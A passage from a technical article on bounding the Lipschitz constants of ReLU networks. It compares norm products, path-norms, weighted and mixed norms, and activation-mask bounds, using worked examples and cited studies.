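The overestimate can grow this fast even when the true constant hardly grows at all. On the interval from 0 to 1,

$$x^2=x-\frac{t(x)}{4}-\frac{t(t(x))}{16}-\cdots,$$

so a network can approximate $x^2$ by computing one more composed tent in each hidden layer, with an extra neuron to carry the running sum. Pintore and Després computed the bounds for such networks, again with the largest-entry norm. With six hidden layers the true constant is 1.98, close to the steepest slope of $x^2$ on the interval, which is 2. The norm product is 2,049, and it roughly quadruples with every further layer.

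### Random ReLU layers

Random weights lead to the same exponential growth as the specially chosen weights in these networks. ReLU networks often start training from He initialization, which draws each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. A large $n$-by-$n$ Gaussian matrix has a spectral norm close to $2\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation of its entries. Each square layer therefore has a norm of about $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$, and the norm product of ten such layers is about $(2\sqrt2)^{10}=32{,}768$.

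A typical signal keeps roughly the same length through the network. For a fixed vector $v$, each entry of $Mv$ has variance $2\|v\|^2/n$, so the $n$ squared entries add up to about $2\|v\|^2$. The matrix therefore stretches $v$ by about $\sqrt2$, half of what its norm allows. ReLU then removes about half of the squared length, returning the length to about $\|v\|$. In each layer, the norm product overestimates the signal's growth by a factor of 2 from misalignment and a factor of $\sqrt2$ from ReLU's deletion. Over ten layers, these factors grow to 1,024 and 32, and their product is again 32,768.

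The Lipschitz constant depends on the worst input, though, and a typical signal doesn't settle what happens there. Some earlier upper bounds for deep random networks also grew exponentially with depth, including one from the same research group. Dirksen and colleagues have now shown that the true constant grows far more slowly. Their network has $d$ inputs, $h$ hidden layers of $n$ ReLUs each, and one output. All biases are zero. The weights into the hidden layers have variance $2/n$, and the output weights have variance 1. If $d\ge3$, $d\ln(eh)\ge C$ and

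$$n\ge C\,d\,h^6\ln(eh),$$

then with high probability

$$c\sqrt{d\ln(eh)}\;\le\;L(f)\;\le\;C\sqrt{d\ln(eh)}.$$

The constants $c$ and $C$ are unspecified but don't depend on $d$, $h$ or $n$. Once the width is large enough, the estimate no longer depends on it, and depth has little effect. Going from one hidden layer to a hundred multiplies $\sqrt{\ln(eh)}$ by 2.4, but it multiplies the norm product by about $5\times10^{44}$ because it adds 99 square layers.

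If the network is wide enough, the map from the input to the last hidden layer has a Lipschitz constant below a fixed number that doesn't depend on depth, so the factor of 32,768 from ten square layers is almost entirely slack. The output layer adds more slack. Its weights form a row of length about $\sqrt n$, and the norm product includes all of it. But with the masks fixed, the $d$ inputs can move the last hidden layer in at most $d$ directions, so a typical gradient has length about $\sqrt d$.

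The proof starts with a single input, where the masks depend on the weights of earlier layers. Because Gaussian weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, the masks still behave statistically like independent coin flips. A vector that passes through all the hidden layers then almost always ends up between half and $e$ times its original length. Dirksen and colleagues next show that nearby inputs have nearly the same masks, so checking a finite grid of inputs is enough. The logarithm of the grid's size is about $d\ln(eh)$, and the largest of as many Gaussian variables as there are grid points is about $\sqrt{d\ln(eh)}$.

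If the biases are random and come from a fixed symmetric distribution with bounded density and light tails, the upper bound weakens to $C\sqrt d\,(\sqrt h+\sqrt{\ln n})$. This part of the proof uses the norm product. Biases barely affect the gradient far enough from the origin, and multiplying the layer norms, each at most 3 with high probability, shows how far is enough. The resulting distance contains a factor of $3^h$, but the final bound depends on the distance only through the square root of its logarithm, so this factor contributes only the $\sqrt h$.

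The theorem requires very wide layers. With 100 inputs and ten hidden layers, $d\,h^6\ln(eh)$ is about 330 million neurons per layer, before multiplying by $C$. The upper bound alone needs $d\,h^4\ln^2(eh)$, or about 11 million, again times a constant. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a network whose input is as wide as its hidden layers, and it doesn't apply to weights after training. It does show that the norm product can grow exponentially with depth even when the network's Lipschitz constant doesn't.

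### When the product is exact

A ReLU network's Lipschitz constant equals the product of its layer norms only if, at some input, there is a vector that every layer stretches by its full norm and every ReLU mask leaves unchanged. A single affine layer always meets this condition.

A network with several layers can reach the norm product if the layers' dominant directions match. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples the vector (1, 1) without turning it. Both entries are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged when the biases are zero. A network of $K$ such layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly $3^K$, the product of the layer norms.

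Rank-one layers make the role of alignment easy to see. Such a layer has the form $M_k=\sigma_ku_kv_k^\top$, where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are unit vectors, and maps every input to a multiple of $u_k$. The next layer stretches that output by $\sigma_{k+1}|v_{k+1}\cdot u_k|$. If $v_{k+1}=\pm u_k$ at every step, a network without activations has a Lipschitz constant equal to the norm product. With ReLUs, the masks must also leave $u_k$ unchanged. They do if, for example, all biases are zero, no $u_k$ has a negative entry, and $v_{k+1}=u_k$.

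Square orthogonal matrices avoid the alignment problem because they preserve the length of every vector. The activation must preserve length too. The absolute value does this because its slopes are 1 and −1. An activation that sorts its inputs in groups also does this because its Jacobian only reorders entries. The network's Jacobian is then orthogonal at almost every input, and both its norm and the norm product are 1. With ReLU, these two values can differ because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero.

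Changes in width can make the norm product loose even when every layer's singular values are all 1. The column $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ followed by the row $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ sends every input to zero, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the norm product is 1. With length-preserving activations, the product stays exact for such layers if they only get wider from input to output, or only get narrower, because each layer preserves length in a widening network and each layer's transpose does in a narrowing one.

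### Does training tighten the bound or loosen it?

In linear networks, which have no activations, training can remove the slack. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* that when such a network has one output and is trained to separate two classes that a flat boundary can divide, every layer approaches rank one and the dominant directions of neighbouring layers line up. The ratio of the norm product to the true constant therefore tends to 1.

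The reason is a quantity that stays fixed during training. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the matrix

$$M_{k+1}^\top M_{k+1}-M_kM_k^\top$$

never changes. The weights, however, grow without limit, because losses such as the logistic loss reach zero only at infinity. Eventually the fixed difference is negligible beside the two terms, so $M_{k+1}^\top M_{k+1}\approx M_kM_k^\top$. The dominant eigenvector of the left side is the first right singular vector of layer $k+1$, and that of the right side is the first left singular vector of layer $k$, so the two must match. The output layer is a single row and has rank one, which forces the layer before it towards rank one, and so on back to the input. *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020) has a related result for layers that start out aligned with one another and with suitable data. Gradient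 descent then preserves the alignment and changes only their top singular values.

It is less clear how far this carries over to ReLU networks. Ji and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10. For each of its three dense layers, they computed the ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm, which equals 1 for a rank-one matrix. The ratios were well above their smallest possible values, so a few directions dominated each layer, but this doesn't show that the dominant directions of neighbouring layers matched.

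Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the slack more directly by comparing the norm product with the largest Jacobian norm at any training input, which is a lower bound on the true constant. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLUs, training increased the norm product 66-fold and the lower bound 63-fold, so their ratio barely changed. With 65,536 ReLUs, the norm product grew 10-fold and the lower bound 40-fold, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its initial value.

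They also trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each. According to their fitted curves, doubling the depth multiplied the ratio by about 7 before training but only about 2.5 afterwards. The fits use only four depths, two to five, but they suggest that the bound still loosens with depth after training, though more slowly.

The slack was worse for ResNet50, a much larger network trained to classify images from the ImageNet photo collection. Its norm product was already around $10^{27}$ before training, and the gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude. Their fitted curves imply that the ratio grew about 16-fold between epochs 60 and 90. ResNet50 also has skip connections and normalization layers, so misalignment and ReLUs may not account for the whole gap.

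A lower bound from sampled inputs could be far below the true Lipschitz constant, which would make the norm product tighter than it looks. Khromov and Singh checked this on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The norm product was 389, and the largest Jacobian norm on the 45 training points was 136. A search over a million points covering the whole input region found no norm above 144. For ResNet18, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms to look for larger norms between them. The norms at these new inputs were less than twice as large overall. Neither search proves an upper bound for the image classifier, but an error of a factor of two is negligible beside a gap of tens of orders of magnitude. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a smaller gap for a trained network, with a norm product of 727 and a largest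 measured value of 19.3.

Training can also loosen the bound while making a network more robust. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* considers layers with a few very large singular values, which an attacker can exploit if the corresponding directions line up from one layer to the next. Penalizing that alignment during training made the networks more robust. Such a penalty can lower the true Lipschitz constant without reducing any layer's norm, in which case the norm product doesn't fall.

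## How does the choice of vector norm change the bound?

Each layer's contribution to the slack also depends on how we measure length. The product of layer norms is a valid bound in any of the usual norms, because applying a mask with entries between 0 and 1 never increases a vector's length in these norms. The application usually fixes the norms at the network's input and output, since changing those also changes the true Lipschitz constant. We can choose the norms inside the network freely, and a good choice can make the bound far smaller.

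### Column sums and row sums

The three standard vector norms are ℓ1 (the sum of absolute values), ℓ2 (Euclidean length) and ℓ∞ (the largest absolute value). When the same norm measures a layer's input and output, the operator norms are

$$\|M\|_1=\max_j\sum_i|M_{ij}|,\qquad \|M\|_2=\sigma_{\max}(M),\qquad \|M\|_\infty=\max_i\sum_j|M_{ij}|.$$

The ℓ1 operator norm of a matrix is its largest column sum of absolute values, and the ℓ∞ operator norm is its largest row sum of absolute values. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −2) and (0, 3) has an ℓ1 norm of 5, an ℓ2 norm of about 3.65 and an ℓ∞ norm of 3. Row sums give the ℓ∞ norm because, when every input entry is between −1 and 1, the absolute value of each output entry is at most its row's sum of absolute weights. An output entry reaches that sum when each input is 1 or −1, matching the sign of its weight.

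Both sums need only one pass over the weights and are exact apart from rounding, with no iteration that might stop too early. Convolutions are just as easy: the ℓ∞ norm is the largest sum of absolute kernel weights for any one output channel. Zero padding doesn't change this norm, because an output pixel far enough from the border still uses the whole kernel.

The tent has one input and one output, so its true Lipschitz constant is 2 in every norm, and a product computed in any norm is a valid bound. With the original weights, the product is 4 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. With the version $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, it is 8 in ℓ1, about 6.3 in ℓ2 and 6 in ℓ∞.

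### Mixed norms

The norms at a layer's input and output can differ. Lewis (2023), in *A top nine list*, gives formulas with proofs for all nine combinations of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Six are easy to compute and three are NP-hard:

| Input norm | ℓ1 output | ℓ2 output | ℓ∞ output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest column sum | longest column | largest entry |
| ℓ2 | NP-hard | largest singular value | longest row |
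| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | largest row sum |

(Sums and entries are in absolute value, and rows and columns have Euclidean length.)

The difference comes from the shape of the set of allowed inputs. When the set has corners, a matrix stretches most at one of them. For ℓ1, the corners are the vectors with a single entry of 1 or −1, so checking the columns is enough. For ℓ∞, the set is a cube with $2^n$ corners. If the output norm is also ℓ∞, we can choose the best signs for each row separately. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 output norm combines the rows, whose best signs may conflict, and finding the signs that maximize the combined output is as hard as MAX-CUT. The ℓ2-to-ℓ1 norm of a matrix equals the ℓ∞-to-ℓ2 norm of its transpose, so it is equally hard.

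*Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and Guruswami, 2018) reports that polynomial-time algorithms can approximate all three hard norms to within a constant factor. Other ℓp norms, which take the $p$-th root of the sum of $p$-th powers, are not an easier choice. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (2009) shows that the matrix norm is hard to approximate even when the input and output use the same ℓp norm, unless $p$ is 1, 2 or ∞.

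### Which norm does an application need?

The function $\max(0,\,3x_1+4x_2)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 5 in ℓ2. In ℓ∞ the constant is 7, because both inputs can change by the full amount at once. In ℓ1 it is 4, because a fixed total change affects the output most when it is all in $x_2$.

The threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make, determines the input norm. If the attacker can change every pixel slightly, the right norm is ℓ∞. *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (Latorre, Rolland and colleagues, 2020) uses this input norm to train networks against adversarial perturbations. If the Euclidean length of the whole change is limited, the right norm is ℓ2, as in the attacks on an image classifier in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025). An ℓ1 constraint limits the total absolute change, which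 the attacker can concentrate on a few pixels.

The choice of output norm matters when a network predicts several quantities. For example, an ℓ∞ bound limits the worst error in any one of them, and an ℓ1 bound limits the sum of the errors. The choice doesn't matter for a certificate based on the gap between two class scores, because the gap is a single number.

A bound in one norm gives a bound in another, at a price. For a vector with $n$ entries,

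$$\|v\|_\infty\le\|v\|_2\le\sqrt n\,\|v\|_\infty.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 0.03 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.66. Converting an ℓ2 Lipschitz bound into one for ℓ∞ perturbations multiplies it by up to $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$.

### Multiply first, convert once

Despite this price, the best bound for an ℓ∞ threat model may come from multiplying ℓ2 norms. Take the matrix

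$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which Pintore and Després use to compare norms. It rotates every vector by 45 degrees and stretches it by $\sqrt2$, so its ℓ2 norm is $\sqrt2$, but its row sums are 2. For $K$ layers equal to $H$, the ℓ∞ product is $2^K$. The ℓ2 product is $(\sqrt2)^K$, and converting it to ℓ∞ at the end costs one factor of $\sqrt2$, since the input has two entries. With four layers the two bounds are 16 and about 5.7. If there are no activations, the true ℓ∞ constant is 4, because four turns of 45 degrees just reverse the vector.

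The gap widens with depth because the ℓ∞ product gains an extra factor of $\sqrt2$ at every layer, while the ℓ2 product is converted to an ℓ∞ bound only once. The extra factor is much larger in wide layers. A 1,024-by-1,024 layer with He initialization has a spectral norm of about 2.83, but the absolute weights in a typical row add up to about 36. Ten such layers have an ℓ∞ product above $3\times10^{15}$. Their ℓ2 product is about 32,768, and multiplying by $\sqrt{1024}=32$ gives an ℓ∞ bound of about one million.

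Multiplying ℓ∞ norms sometimes gives a tighter bound on the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant than multiplying ℓ2 norms. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) copies its first input to both outputs. Its ℓ2 norm is $\sqrt2$, so the ℓ2 product for four layers with this matrix is 4. Its ℓ∞ norm is 1, so the ℓ∞ product is also 1. Converting that product to ℓ2 gives $\sqrt2$, which is the exact ℓ2 constant for ReLU layers with zero biases. Each product is a valid bound once converted to ℓ2, so a program can compute the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ bounds and keep the smallest.

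### The absolute-value bound

In ℓ1 and ℓ∞ there is a simple way to tighten the product. Replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices, and only then take the norm:

$$L(f)\le\big\|\,|M_K|\,|M_{K-1}|\cdots|M_1|\,\big\|.$$

The proof starts from a single entry of the Jacobian $M_KD_{K-1}\cdots D_1M_1$, which is a sum over all paths from one input to one output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and mask entries. Because the mask entries lie between 0 and 1, the absolute value of this sum is at most the sum of the absolute weight products, which is the corresponding entry of $|M_K|\cdots|M_1|$. Absolute row and column sums never decrease when the entries grow in absolute value, so the bound follows.

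Pintore and Després prove that this bound is never above the norm product in the same norm. The proof needs only one new fact, that taking absolute values doesn't change a matrix's norm in ℓ1 or ℓ∞:

$$\big\|\,|M_K|\cdots|M_1|\,\big\|\le\big\|\,|M_K|\,\big\|\cdots\big\|\,|M_1|\,\big\|=\|M_K\|\cdots\|M_1\|.$$

The last step fails in ℓ2, where $|H|$ has a spectral norm of 2 and $H$ has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$. The absolute-value bound is still valid in ℓ2, but it can be worse than the product of the layer norms. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) shows that the bound is valid for a wide class of norms, including ℓ2.

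Computing the ℓ∞ version takes one forward pass, with all biases set to zero, every weight replaced by its absolute value, and a vector of ones as input. No value inside the network is then negative, so the ReLUs have no effect, and the largest output is the bound. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends this calculation to networks with branches and pooling, and calls the sum of absolute path products the path-norm.

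The absolute-value bound is tighter than the product when a neuron with large incoming weights has small outgoing ones. Suppose two hidden neurons feed a single output. The first has incoming weights whose absolute values sum to 10 and an outgoing weight of 1, while the second has an incoming sum of 1 and an outgoing weight of 10. The ℓ∞ product is $10\times11=110$, because it multiplies the larger incoming sum by both outgoing weights. The absolute-value bound is $10\times1+1\times10=20$. Gonon and colleagues give an extreme case in which the path-norm is zero and the product can be arbitrarily large.

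The method does not tighten the bound at a layer whose hidden neurons all have equal incoming sums, so the bound is still 16 for four copies of $H$ and 4 for the tent. It tightens the bound only a little for the wide random layers above, since their row sums are all similar. The bound also ignores any cancellation between positive and negative paths. Pintore and Després account for some of this cancellation by combining the method with the averaged-operator bound, which multiplies some neighbouring matrices before taking absolute values.

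The result can still be enormous for large trained networks. Gonon and colleagues computed a path-norm of $1.3\times10^{30}$ for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, and the values for four deeper ResNets overflowed 32-bit arithmetic. Pruning reduces the path-norm because removing a weight removes every path through it. Nineteen rounds of pruning and retraining reduced the ResNet18 value to about $10^{17}$. The pruned networks were more accurate than the original for the first 11 rounds.

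Taking absolute values also makes the hard mixed norms easy to compute. With no negative entries, signs never conflict, so the best ℓ∞ input is all ones. The ℓ∞-to-ℓ1 norm is then the sum of all the entries, which *Hidden Synergy* (2024) writes as $\mathbf 1^\top|M_K|\cdots|M_1|\mathbf 1$. For other pairs of norms, *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (Objois and Vladu, 2025) gives a fast algorithm that works when the exponent of the input norm is at least that of the output norm. Given a guess at the norm, the algorithm either finds an input that the matrix stretches by almost that much or proves that the guess is too high, which makes the guess a guaranteed upper bound.

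But with mixed norms, the path-norm can exceed the product of the layer norms. Latorre and colleagues say that the ℓ∞-to-ℓ1 path-norm of a network with one hidden layer never exceeds this product, but they take the last layer's ℓ∞-to-ℓ1 norm to be the sum of its absolute weights. That sum equals the norm when there is a single output, but is only an upper bound when there are several. If the first layer is the identity and the second is $H$, the path-norm is 4, while the true layer norms are 1 and 2, with a product of 2.

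### Networks with non-negative weights

If all the weights are non-negative to begin with, taking absolute values changes nothing. The absolute-value bound is then

$$L(f)\le\|M_K\cdots M_1\|,$$

the norm of the linear network that remains when we remove the activations. This holds in ℓ2 as well as in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Each Jacobian entry is a sum of non-negative path products, and a mask can only shrink it. For a ReLU network with zero biases, the bound is exact, because a positive input leaves every ReLU that receives a signal switched on.

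Combettes and Pesquet prove the result under a weaker condition, requiring only that all paths leading to the same output have weight products of the same sign. Both conditions are restrictive. With non-negative weights and increasing activations, raising an input cannot lower an output, so such a network can't represent the tent. Requiring non-negative weights only in the later layers is not enough, because the networks $\sum_r\mathrm{ReLU}(a_r\cdot x)$ have positive output weights and allow any signs in the first layer, yet their Lipschitz constants are NP-hard to compute.

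The activation must also be separable, meaning that it acts on each entry on its own. Combettes and Pesquet give a counterexample with

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}10&2\\7&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The activation between these layers reflects the hidden vector across a line, applies tanh to each entry, and reflects the result back. All the weights are positive, and the linear network $M_2M_1$ has a spectral norm of 54.72. A tiny step from the input (−3.4, 2) in the direction $(1,\sqrt3)$ changes the output by 58.18 times the length of the step. This exceeds the linear network's norm but not the product of the layer norms, 66.29, which remains a valid bound. At that input, tanh almost blocks small changes in one reflected coordinate and passes about 98 percent of a small change in the other. Merging the reflections into the weight matrices gives an equivalent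 network with ordinary tanh activations, but its weights have mixed signs, so blocking a coordinate can remove a contribution that would have cancelled another.

### Rescaling neurons

For any $c>0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged. If every neuron in a layer has the same $c$, the product of layer norms also stays the same, because one layer's norm is multiplied by $c$ and the next layer's is divided by $c$. The product can change if the factors differ between neurons.

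In the tent, rescaling only the first hidden neuron gives incoming weights $(2c,-2)$ and outgoing weights $(-1/c,-1)$. The ℓ2 product becomes

$$2\sqrt{c^2+1}\cdot\sqrt{1+1/c^2}=2\Big(c+\frac1c\Big).$$

This bound has a minimum of 4 at $c=1$ and is 20.2 at $c=10$. We can make it as large as we like by choosing $c$, while the true constant remains 2. The absolute-value bound stays at 4 because each path includes one multiplication by $c$ and one division by $c$, which cancel.

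Bounds on how much the output changes when the weights change have the same problem. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) show in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* that measuring the change in the weights with an ordinary ℓp norm can make such a bound arbitrarily loose. They replace that norm with a distance based on path products.

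### Weighted norms

For the norm product, the remedy is to measure each hidden layer with a weighted norm, which divides every neuron's value by a positive scale before taking the length. Let $S_k$ be the diagonal matrix of scales for hidden layer $k$, and let $S_0$ and $S_K$ be identity matrices, so that the input and output norms don't change. Then

$$L(f)\le\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|S_k^{-1}M_kS_{k-1}\|.$$

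The proof inserts $S_kS_k^{-1}$, which is the identity, beside each mask in the Jacobian. Diagonal matrices commute, so $S_k^{-1}D_kS_k=D_k$, and the masks still have norm at most 1. For ReLU, this is equivalent to rescaling the neurons. It also works for tanh and other activations where rescaling would change the function, because it changes only the norm used to measure the hidden vectors.

Every choice of positive scales gives a valid bound, so we can look for the smallest. In ℓ∞, the best scales have a simple formula. In the path-norm toolkit, Gonon and colleagues go through the network from the input, dividing each hidden neuron's incoming weights by their absolute sum and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. Every hidden layer then has norm 1, and the last layer's norm equals the absolute-value bound. No other scales give a smaller bound, because rescaling doesn't change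 the absolute-value bound and the product of layer norms is never below it.

In the earlier example with incoming sums of 10 and 1, this procedure makes both sums 1 and both outgoing weights 10. The product falls from 110 to 20, which equals the absolute-value bound.

### The RMS norm for wide layers

Work on training wide networks often uses the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, $\|v\|_2/\sqrt n$ for a vector with $n$ entries. It measures the typical size of an entry, so a vector of ones has RMS norm 1 at any width. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) gives the operator norm as

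$$\|M\|_{\mathrm{RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac nm}\,\|M\|_2.$$

A layer from 1,024 to 4,096 neurons has an RMS operator norm of 1 when its spectral norm is 2.

We can see the advantage by doubling a hidden layer's width, copying every neuron and halving all the outgoing weights so that the function doesn't change. The spectral norm of the incoming matrix rises by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and that of the outgoing matrix falls by the same factor. Both RMS norms stay the same, so the same target value can be used for layers of any width. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) keeps the RMS norms of a language model's weight matrices near a constant so that the size of activations doesn't drift as the model gets wider. The choice of norm also affects bounds on how sensitive the training loss is to changes in the weights. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I*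 (2026) finds that these bounds worsen with width for many ordinary operator norms, but not for norms based on averages over the entries.

The RMS norm doesn't tighten the norm product, however. It is a weighted norm that gives every neuron in a layer the same scale, and these scales cancel between neighbouring layers:

$$\prod_k\|M_k\|_{\mathrm{RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac{n_{\mathrm{in}}}{n_{\mathrm{out}}}}\,\prod_k\|M_k\|_2.$$

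Here $n_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the numbers of network inputs and outputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs and 10 scores, the RMS product is always 17.5 times the Euclidean one. Newhouse and colleagues report their bounds in RMS terms, so these must be divided by this factor before they are compared with Euclidean bounds.

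## What is gained by accounting for which activations can be on?

A norm product counts the weights of ReLUs that are off, whichever vector norm it uses. The all-masks bound avoids this by keeping the masks in the Jacobian formula and searching over them:

$$L_{\text{all}}=\max_{D_1,\dots,D_{K-1}}\|M_KD_{K-1}M_{K-1}\cdots D_1M_1\|.$$

Each $D_k$ ranges over all diagonal matrices with entries between 0 and 1, whether or not any input produces them. The bound lies between the true constant and the norm product.

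### Only zeros and ones matter

At any depth, as with one hidden layer, masks of zeros and ones are enough to reach the maximum norm. If every mask entry except one, $d$, is held fixed, the matrix product has the form $A+dB$ for fixed matrices $A$ and $B$. By the triangle inequality, $\|A+dB\|$ is a convex function of $d$, so its maximum over $0 \le d \le 1$ occurs at $d=0$ or $d=1$. Moving $d$ to that endpoint therefore can't lower the norm. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, repeat this for each entry in turn until every entry is 0 or 1.

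That still leaves $2^n$ masks for $n$ hidden neurons, which is 65,536 for 16 neurons and about $10^{15}$ for 50. SeqLip reduces the computation by splitting the search into one smaller maximization per pair of consecutive layers. *HiQ-Lip* (2025) estimates the ℓ∞ version using both quantum and classical computing.

Combettes and Pesquet measured the gain in Euclidean norm on 1,000 random networks with sixteen hidden ReLUs. The all-masks bound averaged 45 percent of the norm product, and was 24 percent in the best case. The norm of the linear network $M_K\cdots M_1$ averaged 37 percent of the norm product. The all-masks bound can't fall below the linear network's norm, because the mask with every neuron on is one of the choices.

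The true constant can still be smaller than this bound, as it is for the line $2-2x$ written with two ReLUs that are never both on.

### Masks that no input produces

The tent between 0 and 1 has the same problem when we write it as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2).$$

The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ turns on at $x=0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$ turns on at $x=1/2$. There are four masks:

| Neurons on | Slope | Inputs |
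|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | $x<0$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ only | 2 | $0<x<1/2$ |
| both | −2 | $x>1/2$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$ only | −4 | none |

The all-masks bound is 4, but the true constant is 2, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$ is never on alone. The norm product is about 6.3.

This error compounds with depth, as the norm product's does. The tent has one input and one output, so stacking copies multiplies their slopes. For $r$ copies, the all-masks bound is $4^r$ and the true constant is $2^r$. With the tent's original weights, the all-masks bound equals the true constant of $2^r$, while the norm product is $4^r$. Accounting for masks can therefore remove all of the exponential slack or only part of it, depending on how the weights represent the function.

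Searching only over masks that some input produces would give the true constant. Sbihi and colleagues do this by adding the input $x$ to the search and requiring every mask entry to match the sign of the neuron's pre-activation, the number that its ReLU receives. The result can still be too large if neurons with a pre-activation of exactly zero can count as on. For example, Sbihi and colleagues write the line $x-1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Both pre-activations are zero at $x=1$, so both neurons could count as on there, which would give a slope of 2 instead of the line's actual slope of 1.

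The same ambiguity can cause automatic differentiation to return a wrong derivative. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) write the identity function as $2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. PyTorch sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0, so at $x=0$ it returns a derivative of 2 instead of 1. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such cases are rare, in that the networks where they can occur form a set of measure zero among all choices of weights and biases.

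### Fixing neurons over a region

Ruling out unreachable masks is easier when the bound only has to hold near one input, because many neurons never switch between on and off over a small region, and a program can often prove this with little computation. Such a local bound limits the Jacobian norm over a chosen region. If the region is convex, as a ball or box is, the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the outputs at those points differ by at most the bound times the distance between the points.

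Consider a network with two inputs, three neurons in its first hidden layer and two in its second:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad c=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x_1-2x_2),$$

$$p=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+2c),\quad q=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b),\quad f=p-2q.$$

The network's layer norms are $\sqrt{10}$, $\sqrt6$ and $\sqrt5$, so the norm product is about 17.3. The all-masks bound is about 8.9, given by a mask with $p$ off and the other four neurons on. No input produces that mask, because $q$ can be on only if $c$ is positive, and then $p$ is on too. The true constant is 6, which the network reaches near the input $(0.3,-0.2)$.

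If each input varies by at most 0.1 around $(1,1)$, interval arithmetic gives a range for every pre-activation. For example, $x_1+x_2$ lies between 1.8 and 2.2.

| Neuron | Pre-activation range | State |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.8 to 2.2 | always on |
| $b$ | −0.2 to 0.2 | uncertain |
| $c$ | −3.4 to −2.6 | always off |
| $p$ | 1.8 to 2.4 | always on |
| $q$ | −2.4 to −1.8 | always off |

A neuron that is always off contributes nothing, so we can delete its row of incoming weights and its column of outgoing weights. Deleting $c$ and $q$ changes the three matrices as follows:

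$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2\\-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new norms are $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt2$ and 1, and their product is 2. This bound is exact, because the network equals $2x_1$ wherever $x_1>x_2$ in the region.

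*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces this method and proves that the result never exceeds the ordinary norm product. Deleting a row removes an entry from the output, which can't make it longer, and deleting a column removes some of the inputs that the matrix could stretch. How much the norm falls depends on which neurons are deleted. Deleting $c$ lowered it a lot because the weights of $c$ dominated the direction that the first layer stretches most.

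This computation is fast enough to run during training, so a network can learn to have more neurons that never switch near the training data. Huang and colleagues also cap each ReLU at a learned maximum. A neuron whose input stays above the cap has a constant output, so the program can delete its weights as well. After training, the program could delete more than 45 percent of the rows and columns.

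Interval arithmetic treats the neurons as if they varied independently, so its ranges are too wide. The table gives 2.4 as the highest pre-activation of $p$, although $a+b$ never exceeds 2.2 in the region. The interval calculation adds the largest $a$, which needs $x_2=1.1$, to the largest $b$, which needs $x_2=0.9$.

Linear bounds keep part of this dependence. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, place an uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines. If its pre-activation $y$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

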